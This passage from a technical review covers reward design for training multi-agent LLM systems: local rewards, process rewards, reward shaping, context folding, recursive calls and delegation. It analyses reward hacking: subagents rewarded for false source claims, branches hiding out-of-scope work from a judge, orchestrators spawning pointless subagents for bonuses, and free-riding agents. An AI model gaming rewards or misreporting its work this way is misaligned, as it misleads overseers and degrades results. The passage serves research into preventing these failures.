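3. It labels the output with the higher average $y^+$ and the other $y^-$.
4. It trains the local reward $r$ to score $y^+$ higher, by minimising $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $x$ is the component's input and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability.

After this initial training, the software picks a component at random in each round of optimization and changes it to raise its local reward. Depending on the component, it may train a model's weights with reinforcement learning, search for a better prompt, or choose a different model or setting. It then tests the whole system on 20 validation examples and keeps the change only if the final score rises. After keeping a change, it collects new pairs from the changed system and updates the local rewards. These updates address the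 problem in the token-limit example, where a reward became misaligned because other components changed.

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems:

| Task | Unoptimized system | Best other optimization method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation (accuracy) | 21.21% | 21.89% | 24.24% |
| Medical questions (accuracy) | 57.46% | 67.93% | 69.13% |
| Biomedical retrieval (reciprocal rank) | 40.73% | 41.40% | 50.54% |
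| Multi-step questions (F1) | 33.80% | 44.90% | 50.48% |
| Coding (pass rate) | 36.67% | 35.71% | 38.92% |

The reported average relative improvement over the best baseline is 11.92%. But the product recommendation figure uses the unoptimized system as its baseline, although another method did better, and the coding figure uses a method that did worse than the unoptimized system. With the strongest alternative as the baseline in each case, the average is about 10.6%.

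Only the product recommendation system included models whose weights Optimas trained. Its test set had 99 examples, so the lead over the next-best method is about two recommendations. The other gains came from prompts, model choices and settings, in systems without an orchestrator that spawns subagents. The results support aligned local rewards as a way to tune a system, but they are weak evidence about training subagents.

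The learned rewards predicted final outcomes fairly well. Given two outputs, they assigned the higher reward to the one with the higher expected final score 78% of the time, averaged over the five systems. GPT-4o, prompted with 20 examples, chose that output 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. A judge model such as GPT-4o can still be useful for checking whether a report is accurate, but its ratings may be a poor guide to whether the report will help the rest of the system.

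### How the longer horizon can return

A local reward in Optimas forecasts the final score from a component's output, before the later components run. Training a subagent on this reward reinforces whatever the forecast associates with success, so the subagent's horizon may extend beyond its own report.

In the multi-step question system, for example, the local reward for the answer-writing component came to give short outputs higher scores, and the optimized prompt limited their length. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues link this to the final metric, F1, which penalizes extra words. A local reward could come to favor false claims in the same way. If reports that falsely claim two official sources lead to more correct tables, those reports will usually win the comparisons in step 2, and the predictor will learn to reward the claim.

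Like C3, the predictor filters out chance events later in a rollout but keeps the average effect of the report's wording on later instances. It may miss rare or subtle effects, which limits what the subagent can learn from it. To exclude the report's later effects from the reward, a developer would have to train the grader on something other than final outcomes, such as human judgments of accuracy.

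### Rewarding complete tool use

*Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2025) applies a process reward to a planner, a model that decides which searches and calculations to run before a second model writes the answer. The planner has no subagents, so the experiment tests how to reward one stage of a task but doesn't test delegation.

Reinforcement Learning with Tool-use Rewards (RLTR) uses a judge model to decide whether the sequence of tool calls was complete. The reward is the average of several such decisions, with penalties for repeated or invalid calls. In one example, an agent had to compare the temperatures in Beijing and Shanghai but searched only for Beijing and invented the figure for Shanghai. Its answer passed a check of the final answer, but the completeness check detected the missing search.

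Li, Hu and Wang report planning performance 8% to 12% better than with end-to-end training, which rewards one model for its final answer. These are percentage points of tool-use completeness, as judged by a larger model, so the main metric is close to what RLTR trained the planner to maximise. A better test is the share of final answers that matched known answers on 855 questions:

| Model | End-to-end, before RL | End-to-end, after RL | Planner, before RL | Planner, after RLTR |
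|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 45.2% | 44.4% | 51.6% |

RLTR finished 5.6 and 6.4 points ahead, but the planner was already 2.3 and 3.0 points ahead before reinforcement learning, probably because it had trained only on planning. The reinforcement learning stage therefore accounts for a little over half of the gap.

The end-to-end baseline also had an unreliable reward, which came from a judge that assessed answers without a reference. In a separate test on 925 examples, this kind of judgment agreed with human labels 65% of the time, compared with 75% for judgments of completeness. RLTR beat this baseline, but its advantage may not hold against an outcome reward that checks answers exactly.

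### Potential-based shaping and early endings

Potential-based reward shaping adds intermediate rewards while preserving the best policy. The developer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as the number of correct rows so far. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

A subtask reward can be designed so that an agent gains reward when it makes progress and loses it when it goes backwards, so it can't collect more reward by repeating the same progress. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding such a reward never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other kind of added reward can guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment.

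The guarantee can fail if an episode stops in a state with a nonzero potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the rewards over an episode of $N$ steps. If $U$ is the original return, the return with shaping is

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$, which doesn't depend on the agent's actions, and the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$, which does. In Grześ's example, one final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaped rewards are 109 and 900, so the agent learns to prefer the state with no reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops prevents this.

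For a subagent, this remedy creates a dilemma. Take the earlier reports A and B, which scored 0.9 and 0.7 on the subtask and led to final success rates of 60% and 80%. Let the potential be the subtask score of the work so far, starting from zero, with $\gamma = 1$:

| Where the subagent's episode ends | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| At the report, which keeps its potential | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| At the report, with the potential set to zero | 0 | 0 |
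| At the final score, with the potential set to zero | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The first version is an ordinary subtask reward and scores the wrong report higher. The second follows Grześ's rule but gives the subagent no learning signal, because the final score is outside its episode. The third ranks the reports correctly only because it includes the final score. If the episode ends at the report, the ranking is correct only if the potential itself ranks reports by their expected final score, which is again the alignment condition.

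Setting the last potential to zero has a drawback even in the third version. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that an agent that never reaches its goal then gets no lasting guidance from the shaping, because its returns don't reflect how close it came. Shaping also gives no guidance in GRPO when every token receives the score of the whole attempt. With $\gamma = 1$, all attempts at a question have the same total shaping reward, so subtracting the group's mean removes it.

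*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when several agents learn at once, the guarantee concerns equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Shaping preserves the equilibria but doesn't determine which one the team reaches, so the team could still settle on a poor one.

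### Mixing subtask and final rewards

A developer can also combine a subtask score $S$ with the final score $R$:

$$r = (1-w)\,S + w\,R.$$

The weight $w$ determines how much subtask quality the subagent should give up for a better final outcome. The expected mixed reward is $0.9 - 0.3w$ for report A and $0.7 + 0.1w$ for report B, so A has the higher reward when $w$ is below 0.5 and B when it is above.

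Hong and colleagues weight the judge's rating at 0.5 and the final answer at 0.4, so a report that loses one point on the judge's rating earns a higher reward only if it raises the final success rate by more than 1.25 points. If the judge rated reports A and B at 0.9 and 0.7, A's reward would still be higher by 0.02.

The weight offers much less protection against deception that the grader can't detect. Suppose two reports differ only in a false claim about sources, and the grader gives both the same rating. The subtask scores cancel, so for any positive $w$, the report that leads to more correct tables gets the higher reward. Making $w$ small doesn't always weaken this pressure, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is proportional to $w$ when every report in a group has the same subtask score. A weight of 0.01 then produces almost the same advantages as a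 weight of 1. This becomes more likely as training succeeds and most reports reach the top subtask score. A developer can avoid the effect by not dividing by the standard deviation, so that the update shrinks along with $w$.

Mixtures are still common, partly because the final score can correct for a grader that misses something useful, such as the layout of report B. In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a supervisor trained with frozen subagents received one reward for calling the right subagents and another for the final result. The mixture improved both the supervisor's choice of subagents and the final accuracy compared with training on the outcome alone. Zhao and colleagues use one fixed weight for all their tasks. Zhang found that researchers had set the weights by hand in every mixture in the survey, and that no method adjusted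 them during training.

The experiments don't settle whether to use a pure subtask reward or a mixture. Gandhi and colleagues compared subtask rewards with the top-level score but didn't test a combination, while Hong and colleagues tested only one mixture. A direct comparison would require training the same team at several values of $w$, including zero, and measuring the accuracy of the subagents' reports as well as the final score.

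## Context folding and recursive self-calls

Some systems delegate work without a separately named subagent. In context folding, a model opens a branch inside its own run, works on a subtask there, and keeps only a summary when the branch closes. In a recursive self-call, a program the model wrote calls a model again on part of the input. Both can look like one agent managing a limited context, but whether training treats them as one agent or as a team depends on what context each branch or call receives and which score is assigned to its tokens.

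### Branching and returning

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, gave a model two extra tools, "branch" and "return":

1. The main thread reads the user's question and plans. To hand off a long job, it calls "branch" with a short description and a detailed prompt.
2. The branch continues from the main thread's context. It therefore sees the user's question, the plan so far and the results of earlier branches, as well as its own prompt. It can search or edit code, but it can't open further branches.
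3. When the subtask is done, the branch calls "return" with a message describing the outcome.
4. The software removes the branch's intermediate steps from the context and adds the message. The main thread then carries on.

In the parks example, a North Island branch might read twenty web pages and leave behind three rows of a table. Folding removes text but doesn't undo actions, so in a programming task, the files a branch edited stay edited.

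### How FoldGRPO gives credit

Sun and colleagues' training method, FoldGRPO, updates the tokens of the main thread and every branch. A rollout's final score $R_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each token $t$ also has a process reward $Q_{i,t}$. The advantage is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{\mathrm{clip}(R_i + Q_{i,t},\,0,\,1) - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

where the clip keeps the sum between 0 and 1. The process reward is zero unless one of three penalties applies:

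- **Unfolded tokens:** −1 for the main thread's tokens once that thread fills more than half of the context limit. Turns that open a branch are exempt.
- **Out of scope:** −0.2 for every token in a branch that did work outside its subtask. A small model, GPT-5-nano, judges this from the branch's prompt and return message.
- **Failed tool call:** −1 for every token in the turn that made the call.

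A failed rollout already scores 0, and the clip prevents penalties from lowering that score. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed. A branch in a successful rollout has an advantage of +1 if it stayed in scope and +0.6 if it strayed. If seven of the eight succeed, these advantages fall to about +0.38 and −0.23, so training discourages the branch that strayed even though its rollout succeeded.

The scope penalty limits what a branch does but doesn't shorten its horizon, because every branch still receives the final score. The judge works from the return message, so a branch could avoid the penalty by not mentioning its extra work there.

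Return messages also complicate training because they are both actions and part of what the model reads later. When training changes the messages, it also changes the context for later actions. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this violates a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, and computes separate losses for summary tokens and action tokens.

### What the penalties added

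Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model, Seed-OSS-36B, and tested it on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark with a fixed set of documents, and on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. The folding agent had a context limit of 32,768 tokens and could open up to ten branches, for a theoretical total of 327,680 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the results were:

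| Agent | Context limit | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thread, GRPO | 32K | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| One thread, GRPO | 327K | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summarizes whenever the context is full, GRPO | 32K | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, GRPO | 32K | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, FoldGRPO | 32K | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Folding with FoldGRPO clearly beat the long single thread on web research, but its lead in programming is only three tasks. The penalties themselves added 5.3 and 1.6 percentage points over plain GRPO, which is eight tasks on each benchmark. (The paper's text gives the first gain as 7.7%, which doesn't match its results table.)

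The penalties had a larger effect on how the agent worked. On BrowseComp-Plus:

| Folding agent | Finished within the limit | Length of main thread | Branches in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 12,195 tokens | 77.4% |
| GRPO | 73.8% | 22,285 tokens | 76.2% |
| FoldGRPO | 93.5% | 7,752 tokens | 89.5% |

Training on the final score alone made the agent more accurate but worse at folding. The ablation removes all three penalties at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

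The trained agent also handled much longer tasks. When Sun and colleagues combined 50 easy questions into one, the agent opened 32.6 branches on average, although training tasks had allowed at most ten.

### Recursive Language Models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) addresses prompts that are too long for a model to read. The software stores the prompt as a variable in a Python environment. The first model call, the root, receives only basic facts about the variable, such as its length and opening characters. It writes code that searches the prompt, cuts it into pieces, and sends pieces with a question to further model calls. The code stores their answers in variables, and the root receives only a shortened version of whatever the code prints. The run ends when the code sets a variable that holds the final answer.

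This lets the root delegate many subtasks without writing much text. Given a thousand stored web pages about parks, the root could write a short loop that makes a separate call for each page. An orchestrator that has to write out each subtask prompt would have to write a thousand of them.

At recursion depth 0, the root can run code but can't call a model. At depth 1, it can make ordinary model calls. At greater depths, the called models get their own Python environments and can make further calls. With GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the other calls, the scores and average costs per task were:

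| Method | CodeQA (questions about code) | BrowseComp-Plus (1,000 documents) | OOLONG (labels nearly every entry) | OOLONG-Pairs (compares pairs of entries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
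| Depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

Most of the gain on the first two benchmarks came from keeping the prompt outside the context. OpenCode, a coding agent, scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus when it kept the documents in a file. Model calls helped more on the two OOLONG tasks, which require a judgment about nearly every entry. Some runs cost much more than the average, with a standard deviation of $3.25 on OOLONG at depth 2.

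Deeper recursion doesn't always help. Qwen3-Coder's CodeQA score fell from 66.0 at depth 0 to 44.0 at depth 3. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute such declines to the model's frequent syntax errors, which spread to more calls as recursion deepens.

### Which calls the training updates

None of those results required training a model to make recursive calls. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on only the root's turns from about 1,000 runs by a larger model. They reasoned that language models already answer questions about text, while managing the environment is the new skill. The fine-tuned model's scores rose by a median of 28% across the four benchmarks. They also ran a small reinforcement learning experiment, but they don't say whether the update included the called models' tokens.

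In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) used reinforcement learning on a larger scale, training recursive models with GRPO on the task's score and applying the loss only to the root's tokens. Models trained on short tasks improved on versions of the same tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Gains were less consistent on eight harder benchmarks with different structures, where the average score rose from 15.3 to 22.3 for a 30-billion-parameter model and from 46.1 to 48.5 for a stronger 27-billion-parameter model.

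In these experiments, the root and the calls it makes run on the same current weights. Every update to the root therefore also changes the model that answers its calls, even though the tokens from those calls are left out of the loss. Moonshot AI's frozen subagents instead run on an older checkpoint.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a developer can train the root partly without running the models it calls. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab built synthetic tasks for each of the eight benchmarks, and for three benchmarks the software returned prepared correct answers in place of the called models. Supervised fine-tuning on 8,015 root runs, plus 1,465 runs by called models for one benchmark, raised the 27-billion-parameter model's average score from 46.1 to 58.5. The share of runs that made at least one call rose from 43% to 97%. Some of the gain in score reflects tailoring, because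 the designers of the synthetic tasks knew which kinds of task the benchmarks contained. If the answers returned during training are always correct, the root also gets no practice in detecting wrong ones.

Gandhi and colleagues instead update the tokens of every call. Their subagents can start subagents of their own, and each instance earns

$$\text{reward} = \text{success on its own task} + \lambda \times \text{success rate of the subagents it started}.$$

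They set $\lambda$ to 0.4 for one long-document benchmark and to 0 for the crafting game and web research. The baseline for every instance is the root's average score in the other attempts at the same task. If that average is 0.2, a subagent that completes its subtask gets an advantage of +0.8 and one that fails gets −0.2. The subagent can't affect the other attempts, so this baseline doesn't extend the subagent's horizon to the final answer.

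In the crafting game with an 8,000-token context, these recursive agents completed 95% of tasks, compared with 24% for a trained single agent. In web research, they solved 20 of 50 questions and the single agent solved 12, but the recursive agents took 18 times as long on the questions that both solved.

### One agent or several?

The number of policies doesn't determine whether a method counts as multi-agent. Zhang's survey of orchestration traces describes single-agent training as optimizing a trajectory that one policy produces. It still includes Mo and colleagues' MATPO among multi-agent methods, although one model plays both of its roles. The survey excludes work that makes several model calls only as an implementation detail. This rule is reasonable for choosing papers, but it doesn't determine how a training update works.

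The gradient gives a clearer answer. Let $F$ be the operation that folds closed branches out of the history $\tau_{<i}$. Without process rewards, the policy gradient for a folding agent is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(a_i \mid q, F(\tau_{<i})\big)\Big].$$

Grouping these terms by segment, with the main thread first and then each branch, gives the team policy gradient from earlier, with branches in place of subagents. If a co-trained subagent starts from the same context as a branch, uses the same weights and shares the final score, its tokens contribute the same terms. Sun and colleagues store each branch as a separate training sequence, as developers of multi-agent systems do with subagents. They describe folding as a special case of a multi-agent system in which the agents share a context prefix and take turns. A version with parallel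 branches scored 61.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, about the same as the original, so taking turns isn't essential.

Implementations can still weight the terms differently. Suppose a group contains a successful rollout of 30,000 tokens and a failed one of 10,000. FoldGRPO averages over all tokens in the group, so the successful rollout gets three quarters of the weight. MATPO averages within each rollout first, so each gets half. A developer could use either averaging rule under either name.

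A developer needs to know which weights a call uses, what its context is, whether its tokens enter the loss, and which score they receive to predict how training will affect it. Two systems that match on all of these and average in the same way have the same expected update, whether their developers call the parts branches, self-calls or subagents.

| System | What the call starts with | Are its tokens updated? | Does it share the final advantage? | What survives its end |
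|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' branch | The main thread's context and a prompt | Yes | Yes, with penalties | A message and any changed files |
| Mo and colleagues' subagent | Its instructions, a prompt and the user's question | Yes | Yes | A report |
| Gandhi and colleagues' subagent | A goal and any text its parent passes on | Yes | No, if its subtask has its own score | A returned value |
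| Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab's model call | A prompt and a piece of the input | No, but its weights change | No | A value in the root's environment |

### What a branch can see

The first column of the table affects how a call can plan. If the main thread leaves 2017 out of its prompt for the North Island, a folded branch can still find the date in the user's question, but a fresh call that receives only the prompt can't. The branch's context also shows that other islands remain and that the rows will go into one table, so the branch can plan for what happens after it returns.

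When Sun and colleagues trained on the final score alone, branches often failed to return after finishing their subtasks and carried on with the next part of the work. This may be because a branch has the whole question in its context and shares the reward for answering it, which gives it little incentive to stop when its subtask is done. A fresh call might have no information about the next part.

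A fresh call matches the formal model in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), in which a call pauses the parent, the child starts from its own prompt, and only the child's answer returns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with a single sequence that contains every step. Both models learn to predict the same next tokens, without reinforcement learning. On problems like those in training, the single-sequence model matches the recursive model's accuracy only with enough data. On somewhat longer problems, the single-sequence model's accuracy collapses, while the recursive model stays accurate.

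Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to shortcuts. If an intermediate result happens to equal the final answer throughout training, a model that still has the result in its context may learn to copy it. They prove that a model can predict complete sequences perfectly and still fail when solving one of the subproblems alone. A folded branch could learn a similar shortcut. If the main thread already states that Te Urewera is probably a national park, a branch meant to check the claim may simply repeat it. A fresh call without the guess in its context has to look up the answer, so it is better for checking.

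A fresh call that cannot see the wider task is less able to plan for it, but training still optimizes the call over the longer horizon if its tokens share the final advantage. The prompt can also include the wider task. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a model to solve the first of four linked tasks and then pass all the remaining ones to a fresh copy of itself. This raised the share of chains it solved completely from 55.2% to 77.5%. Each copy's subtask is everything that remains, so even a reward for the subtask alone would cover the rest of the chain.

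None of the systems in the table trains a subagent that sees the whole task but is rewarded only for its subtask. A developer could test this combination by keeping Sun and colleagues' branches and replacing the final score on branch tokens with a grade for the return message. If the branches then stayed within their subtasks without a scope penalty, the shared score was probably causing the overrun; if they didn't, the inherited context is the more likely cause.

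## Reward hacking in delegation and parallel spawning

*Kimi K2.5*, which describes how Moonshot AI trained the Agent Swarm, identifies two ways that training an orchestrator can go wrong. In serial collapse, the orchestrator stops delegating and does all the work itself, although it could run subagents in parallel. In spurious parallelism, it spawns many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task, because training rewards it for spawning.

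Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behavior the developer didn't intend to encourage. Spurious parallelism fits this definition, but never delegating doesn't, because the orchestrator gets no undeserved reward from it. Such an orchestrator has settled on a strategy that works better than its current attempts at delegation, but perhaps worse than the delegation it could learn.

### Why an orchestrator stops delegating

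Wu and colleagues measured conditions that could lead to serial collapse. Before training, Ling-3-Flash, one of their models, answered 59.0% of BrowseComp questions without subagents and 58.0% with them. After training, it answered 66.5% without subagents and 73.5% with them. When scores start out like the initial ones, the reward slightly favors working alone, and each update in that direction leaves fewer rollouts from which the orchestrator can learn to delegate well.

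Moonshot calls serial collapse a common failure but doesn't publish how often it happened. The closest measured case comes from the recursive agents that Gandhi and colleagues trained on long documents. The reward included a bonus for successful delegation, but between about steps 40 and 80 of training, the top-level agent began printing the whole document into its own context, which filled it. The agent then went back to giving sections to subagents.

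Working alone can also be the right choice. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that on randomly chosen programming tasks, parallel subagents raised the cost severalfold but the final score only slightly. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), Codex and Claude Code started no subagents when the instructions allowed but did not require them. When the instructions required subagents, GPT-6.1 Sol's main agent used about 28% of its tool calls for coordination, and the system completed 8 full-length test runs, compared with 21 when GPT-6.1 Sol worked alone. Both studies tested models that were already trained, so they don't show whether training caused the models to avoid delegating.

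Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page for a later version, uses "serial collapse" for a different problem, in which the orchestrator gives all the work to a single subagent. A developer who checks only whether the orchestrator delegates would not notice that the work is still serial.

### PARL's two bonuses

Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), which trains the orchestrator while the subagents stay frozen, uses the reward

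$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The main term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, to prevent serial collapse, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it when subagents complete their subtasks, to prevent spurious parallelism. Moonshot reduces the weights on these two terms, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to zero during training.

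*Kimi K2.5* calls $r_{\text{parallel}}$ an "instantiation reward", but Zhang's survey of orchestration traces describes it as a reward for speedup over a serial baseline. These rewards would create different incentives, because an orchestrator can start more subagents without finishing any sooner. An instantiation reward therefore needs a second term to discourage pointless spawning.

The second term can fail too, because trivial subtasks are easy to complete. Moonshot doesn't give formulas for these terms, but suppose both weights are 0.1, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is the number of subagents divided by ten, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ is the share that finish. If an orchestrator spawns three subagents on the parks question and two finish, the total bonus is about 0.10. If it also spawns seven subagents to look up facts such as the capital of New Zealand, and all seven finish, the bonus rises to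 0.19. The finishing term rises from 0.67 to 0.9, so it adds to the reward for spawning unnecessary subagents.

Once the weights reach zero, the padding earns no reward. But if the seven extra subagents don't affect the table, removing them doesn't raise the final score, so the orchestrator may keep spawning them. Reducing the weights too early can bring back serial collapse. With Wu and colleagues' initial scores, delegation needs a bonus of more than 0.01 to compete with working alone, and the bonus could disappear before the orchestrator has learned to delegate well. Moonshot hasn't published its schedule. Zhang found no principled method for setting one and suggests tying it to a measured sign of convergence instead of the number of training steps.

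Moonshot also trained on tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within the limits on steps and tool calls, such as searching many independent sources. This encourages delegation without rewarding it directly. But an orchestrator trained mostly on such tasks may try to split up work that has to be done in order. The right amount of parallelism varies widely between tasks. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, 83.9% of delegated subtasks in the crafting game ran at the same time as others, compared with 1.6% in web research.

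### Critical steps

Moonshot limits each rollout by its critical steps, which count only the longest chain of work. If the rollout has $T$ stages, $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number subagent $i$ takes, then

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big).$$

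Suppose a task needs 30 steps of searching, and the orchestrator takes one step to delegate it. The last column of the table gives the speedup, which Wu and colleagues define as total steps divided by critical steps.

| Division of the work | Total steps | Critical steps | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Three subagents take 10, 10 and 10 steps | 31 | 11 | 2.8 |
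| Three subagents take 28, 1 and 1 steps | 31 | 29 | 1.1 |
| As in the second row, plus seven idle subagents | 31 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Ten subagents repeat each 10-step part | 301 | 11 | 27.4 |

A limit of 20 critical steps would rule out working alone and the uneven split, so it discourages serial collapse and rewards a balanced division of the work. It doesn't penalize idle subagents or duplicated work. The team in the last row does almost ten times as much work as the team in the second row, with the same number of critical steps.

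The last row also shows why speedup would be a poor reward when a developer calculates it from the team's own workload. Wu and colleagues warn that redundant subagents can inflate it, and their results include a milder example of the two measures moving apart:

| Training | Accuracy on BrowseComp | Critical steps per question | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 403 | 1.35 |
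| Orchestrator only | 70.4% | 422 | 1.42 |
| Both roles, shared score | 71.0% | 323 | 1.39 |
| Both roles, LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 244 | 1.71 |

Training the orchestrator alone increased the speedup, although the team took more critical steps and answered fewer questions correctly. This wasn't reward hacking, because none of these runs rewarded speedup, but a speedup bonus would have rewarded the change. Comparing each team with a fixed single-agent run on the same task would avoid the problem but would require an extra run.

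### Charging for the whole team's work

A developer can discourage duplicated work by penalizing every token the team generates. COLLATOR (Chen et al.) includes the workers' tokens in the orchestrator's reward, weighted by the size of the model that produced them. *E³-Orch* rewards the final result, low execution cost, and plans that are complete, meaning well formed and executable. A plan full of pointless subtasks can still be executable, so the cost term has to discourage them.

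Penalizing token use can make serial collapse more likely early in training. If delegation and working alone score about the same, even a small penalty gives working alone the higher reward. It may be safer to add the penalty after the orchestrator has learned to delegate.

Another approach limits the reward an orchestrator can get from parallel work. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) uses a binary parallelism reward with a threshold for the number of calls in each round. Calls beyond the threshold earn nothing more, but an orchestrator could still reach it with useless calls.

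*ThreadWeaver* (2025) trained a single model to split its reasoning into parallel branches, with a small, capped reward for acceleration. Its training runs showed no clear evidence of redundant branching. *ThreadWeaver* attributes this to the cap, to earlier training on good examples of parallel reasoning, and to a limit of 40,000 tokens per rollout across all branches. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show which of the three safeguards was necessary.

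### Easy subtasks

The clearest measurement of reward hacking in delegation comes from Gandhi and colleagues' crafting game. Over 50 training steps, they compared a bonus based on the number of subagents that succeeded with one based on the share that succeeded, both with a weight of 0.4.

Under the count bonus, agents launched more and more subagents on unnecessary subtasks, the time per training step grew uncontrollably, and the success rate on the agents' own tasks dropped sharply after step 40. Training remained stable under the share bonus. The size of the bonuses explains much of the difference. Completing its own task earns an agent 1. Ten successful subtasks earn a count bonus of 4, while the share bonus can never exceed 0.4.

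But the share bonus doesn't entirely remove the incentive. If an agent delegates one hard subtask with a 50% chance of success, its expected bonus is 0.2. If it adds nine trivial subtasks that always succeed, the expected share rises to 95% and the bonus to 0.38. The agent might have discovered this strategy in a longer run. If the initial model already delegates enough, leaving the bonus out is safer, as Gandhi and colleagues did in their main crafting experiments.

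### Spawning without a bonus

Orchestrators can spawn too many subagents even when spawning itself earns no reward. Xu and colleagues describe a common failure in which the orchestrator keeps starting subagents without improving the answer, but they don't report how often it happens. To counter it, they average the update over the instances in each team so that large teams don't dominate training.

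But the averaging also shrinks the orchestrator's share of the update as its team grows, so training discourages the orchestrator's spawning decisions less when a large team fails than when a small one does. Xu and colleagues' ablations vary the trained roles and the training data but not the averaging, so they don't show how much it helps. The number of subagents roughly doubled during their training, but the answers also improved, so the number alone doesn't show this either.

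LEAD-RL, the method in which a judge's label can block part of a subagent's update, reduced critical steps without penalizing them. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports reduced the need for corrective searches, but they didn't measure this directly.

### Subagents that contribute nothing

Under a shared outcome reward, a subagent that returns an empty report gets the same advantage as its teammates when the team succeeds. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of free-riding in ReMA, the mathematics system in which a high-level agent plans and a low-level agent works out the solution. After training, the low-level agent often returned blank responses or repeated the planner's text, and the planner did most of the reasoning.

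One study measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but afterward the low-level agent had much less than the planner. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three problems out of 500, so the change in influence is the stronger evidence.

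Zhang and colleagues trace the problem partly to a formula that divides each rollout's update by its number of turns. With an advantage of +1, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn rollout and 1/8 in an eight-turn rollout. Training therefore favors short successes, and rollouts with a lazy agent tend to be short. The formula also penalizes short failures more, since an advantage of −1 gives weights of −1/2 and −1/8, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it penalizes them less. The bias therefore explains laziness only in rollouts that succeed.

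They tried several remedies:

- Instructing the agents not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the low-level agent still had less influence than before training.
- Removing the division by turns reduced the laziness without eliminating it.
- The full method raised accuracy to 78.4%. It also rewards messages that influence the next step, and rewards the low-level agent for discarding bad work and starting again when this helps.

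A confident false report can influence the next step as much as an accurate one, so a reward for influence can reinforce false reports too. Credit based on Shapley values or on the effect of removing a subagent targets free-riding more directly, because it depends on the final score.

The number-pooling experiment showed that agents can share a reward without free-riding, but its teams needed every agent's number to succeed. A planner, by contrast, can often solve a mathematics problem alone. Subagents are probably most likely to free-ride when the orchestrator could do their work itself.

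### Padded reports and needless tool calls

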